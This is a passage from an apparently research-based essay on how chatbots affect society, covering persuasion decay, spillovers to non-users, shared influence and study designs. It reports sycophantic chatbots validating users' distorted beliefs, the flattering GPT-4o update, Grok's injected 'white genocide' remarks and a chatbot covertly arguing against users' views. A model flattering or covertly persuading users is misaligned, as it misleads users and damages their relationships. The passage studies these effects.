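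The same reasoning gives an impossible result for the American election study. If a third of the effect survives 41 days, about 97% survives each day, and the total effect of daily conversations would level off at roughly 38 times the effect of the first. The first conversation moved voters 2.9 points, so daily conversations would eventually move them about 110 points on a 100-point scale. The assumption that every conversation has the same effect as the first must therefore be wrong. Later conversations presumably have less effect because people hear fewer new facts, have less room to move, or lose patience.

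*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* provides some direct evidence on whether repeated persuasion has a growing effect. The researchers asked participants about basic income every week and found no clear sign that the effect grew. They could also predict from participants' earlier conversations who would give the chatbot the most openings to raise the subject. The third of participants predicted to give the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third predicted to give the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

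The formula covers attitudes, which fade, but not the lasting consequences of acting on them. Anthropic reports that, in the study of Claude conversations, some users who had come to believe distorted stories sent confrontational messages or ended relationships. If a man stops speaking to his sister because a chatbot agreed that she was against him, she may not want to hear from him even if he later becomes less sure of it.

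### Effects on people who don't use chatbots

Tom has never used a chatbot, but many of the people he argues with have. Suppose he is owed ten apologies over several years and would normally get six. If a third of the people who owe him an apology consult a sycophantic chatbot first, and this makes them 10% less likely to apologise, he can expect 5.8 apologies. If all of them do, he can expect 5.4. Tom might correctly conclude that people are getting worse at admitting fault.

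This is a spillover effect, and a simple equation shows why ordinary experiments miss it:

Y = a + bT + cS

Y is a person's trust in others, and a is what it would be if nobody used chatbots. T is 1 if the person uses a chatbot and 0 if not, so b is the direct effect of their own use. S is the share of other people who use chatbots, and c is the change in the person's trust when that share goes from 0 to 1.

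When an experiment assigns individuals at random to use chatbots or not, both groups live in the same society. The users' average trust is a + b + cS and the non-users' is a + cS, so the difference is b. But if a whole society went from no use to universal use, trust would change by b + c. The experiment can't measure c, however many people take part.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, a is 50, b is +1 because users feel supported and think better of the world, and c is −3 because everyone meets more people who won't apologise.

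| Share of people using chatbots | Users' trust | Non-users' trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 50 | 50 |
| Half | 49.5 | 48.5 | 49 |
| Everybody | 48 | | 48 |

When half the population uses chatbots, roughly the share of American adults who do now, a good trial would correctly find that users are one point more trusting than non-users. A journalist might conclude that chatbots build trust, even though everyone would be less trusting than before chatbots arrived.

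Researchers have found this pattern in other fields. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a French programme that helped young graduates find work, and varied the share of eligible jobseekers it served across 235 local areas. Those who got help were more likely to find stable jobs, but partly because they displaced nearby jobseekers who didn't get it. A trial within one area would have counted the whole gain as a benefit of the programme without detecting this displacement.

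Spillovers from chatbots could also be good. If Leah checks a rumour with a chatbot and decides not to forward it, her grandmother never sees it. Suspicion of AI-written messages would be a harmful spillover, because people who write their own apologies may get less credit for them.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also reported meeting more people in person. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking an AI. The trial probably also affected people who weren't in it, such as these relatives and colleagues, but nobody measured those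 effects.

Each of those requests also gave the relative or colleague a conversation they would not otherwise have had, but the trial recorded only the participants' side. If everyone gave up AI at once, participants would also receive such requests, and loneliness might fall further. The result needs to be replicated because Zhao and colleagues had planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

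The equation is a simplification too. It assumes that each additional user has the same effect on others, when a custom such as apologising might survive until most people have dropped it and then disappear quickly. People are also affected much more by their relatives and colleagues than by the average stranger, so S could differ greatly between a student and a retired farmer in the same country.

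### Influence that everyone shares

People have always taken advice from biased advisers, but those biases partly cancel out. Suppose a million people each ask a different friend about a proposed tax, and each friend's slant moves the asker's opinion by 2 points, up or down by chance. Nearly as many people move up as down, so the average typically moves by only about 0.002 points. If they all ask the same model instead, and its slant moves each of them 2 points in favour of the tax, the average also moves by 2 points.

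Most real cases are somewhere in between. If the pushes that N people receive have a standard deviation of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the pushes that any two people receive, the typical movement of the average is:

σ × √((1 − ρ) / N + ρ)

When advisers are independent, ρ is 0 and the result shrinks as N grows, but any shared influence keeps it from falling below σ√ρ, however large the population. For a push of 2 points and a correlation of only 0.1, that minimum is about 0.6 points, roughly 300 times the movement with independent advisers.

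Companies can create such a shared push by changing one set of instructions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes how, in May 2025, Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things such as baseball. People noticed because it was so clumsy. A slight slant in answers about one country's history could affect just as many conversations without attracting attention. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is generally skeptical about AI persuasion, but it identifies state control over AI as one of the main dangers, because a government could build its preferred account of events into the technology.

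Sycophancy is unusual because whether it pushes users in the same direction depends on the outcome. On immigration, a sycophantic chatbot pushes Ruth one way and Leah the other, so the effects on average opinion tend to cancel out. But it tells both women that they are right, so any effect on certainty or willingness to apologise is in the same direction for them and every other user, and does not cancel out.

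A shared push is also hard to detect by comparing users with one another, because it has moved all of them. But it is easier to correct than a million separate biases. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, the replies changed for every user who had been getting that version.

### Why the effects may be small

Sceptics doubt that chatbots have enough opportunity to change a society's politics. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps: receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory studies guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. When the researchers advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for talking to it, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

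People seldom raise politics with chatbots on their own. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* cites an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week with Claude would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

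In the field experiment, eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against people's views on basic income moved those views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the same case moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation changed support by 21 percentage points, compared with one point for the quiet chatbot, which could have been chance.

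Rarity explains only part of the difference. The researchers estimated that even people who received the hidden message moved by only 0.07 standard deviations. A passing mention of basic income in a conversation about rent is much less persuasive than a sustained argument with facts. In a typical conversation where basic income came up, the sentences that named it totaled about 54 words, while the open persuader wrote about 212 words. A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but users found even the quiet version slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers behind the large British persuasion study warned that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade people best may be the hardest to produce in real life.

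These are good reasons to expect modest effects on political opinion, but weaker reasons to expect modest effects on quarrels and friendships, because users raise those subjects themselves. A user who wants advice about a brother supplies the details and stays for as long as it takes. The chatbot also agrees with what the user already believes, which gives the user less reason to resist or become suspicious. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI affected people's social lives even though only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

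Political conversations with chatbots are rare, but they may come at important times. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that Americans ask Claude for more political information as elections approach, though they want facts rather than recommendations. Even a change of one percentage point can decide a close vote if most people move in the same direction. Still, the researchers who ran the basic income experiment chose that topic because they expected opinions on it to be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about politics, mainly because they have evidence from an experiment that resembled ordinary use.

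### What could detect an effect on a whole society

Small effects require very large studies. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual level of significance, the number of people needed in each of two groups is about:

n = 15.7 / d²

A trial needs about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and about 1,600 per group to detect an effect of 0.1. To detect an effect of 0.02, about one year's growth in American affective polarisation, it needs about 39,000 per group. Even if surveying everyone beforehand halved that number, the trial would still need far more people than most chatbot trials have had so far.

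A trial of that size would measure b precisely and still not measure c. To include spillovers, researchers would have to randomise whole communities, such as towns or schools. This is expensive, because people in the same town resemble each other and each additional resident provides less new information. If researchers survey m people per town, the required sample grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

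Here ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variation in the outcome that lies between towns. With 500 people per town and an ICC of 0.01, the factor is about 6. Detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 235,000 people in 470 towns per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take only about 19 towns per group, so the method is practical if spillovers make the total effect much larger than the direct one.

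A company could give a less sycophantic chatbot to 80% of its users in some towns and 20% in others, even though nobody could take chatbots away from 19 towns. The French researchers varied the share of jobseekers who got help in a similar way. Independent researchers could then survey everyone, including people like Tom. If people without the new version apologised more, or trusted others more, in the towns where most users had it, that would be evidence of a spillover.

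Staggered rollouts can provide a similar comparison without an experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students before and after it reached their campus with students elsewhere, and found that mental health got worse after it arrived. Because Facebook reached a whole campus at about the same time, their estimate includes the effects students had on each other. ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once, but schools and employers have adopted chatbots at different times. Researchers could use those dates, but they would have to show that early and late adopters had been changing in similar ways beforehand.

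Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. A national ban like this affects both users and the people around them. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used the ban to study software developers' output, but did not cover trust or political attitudes. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the ban reduced Italian developers' productivity by 8.7%. It also reports that searches for "VPN", a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban. If 30% of users got around a ban, a comparison of Italy with its neighbours would find only about 70% of the true effect. A month without ChatGPT would also be unlikely to change how Italians felt about strangers, especially when far fewer people used it than now.

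Outages are shorter still, but much more frequent. *AIDA* (2026) is a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers between January 2025 and October 2026. It separates failures of consumer websites from those that affected only software developers, a distinction that a study of ordinary users would need. Its creators used it to study cryptocurrency trading, but a social scientist could use it to check whether people phone their friends more on evenings when ChatGPT is down. However, an outage of a few hours could reveal little about how years of use affect trust.
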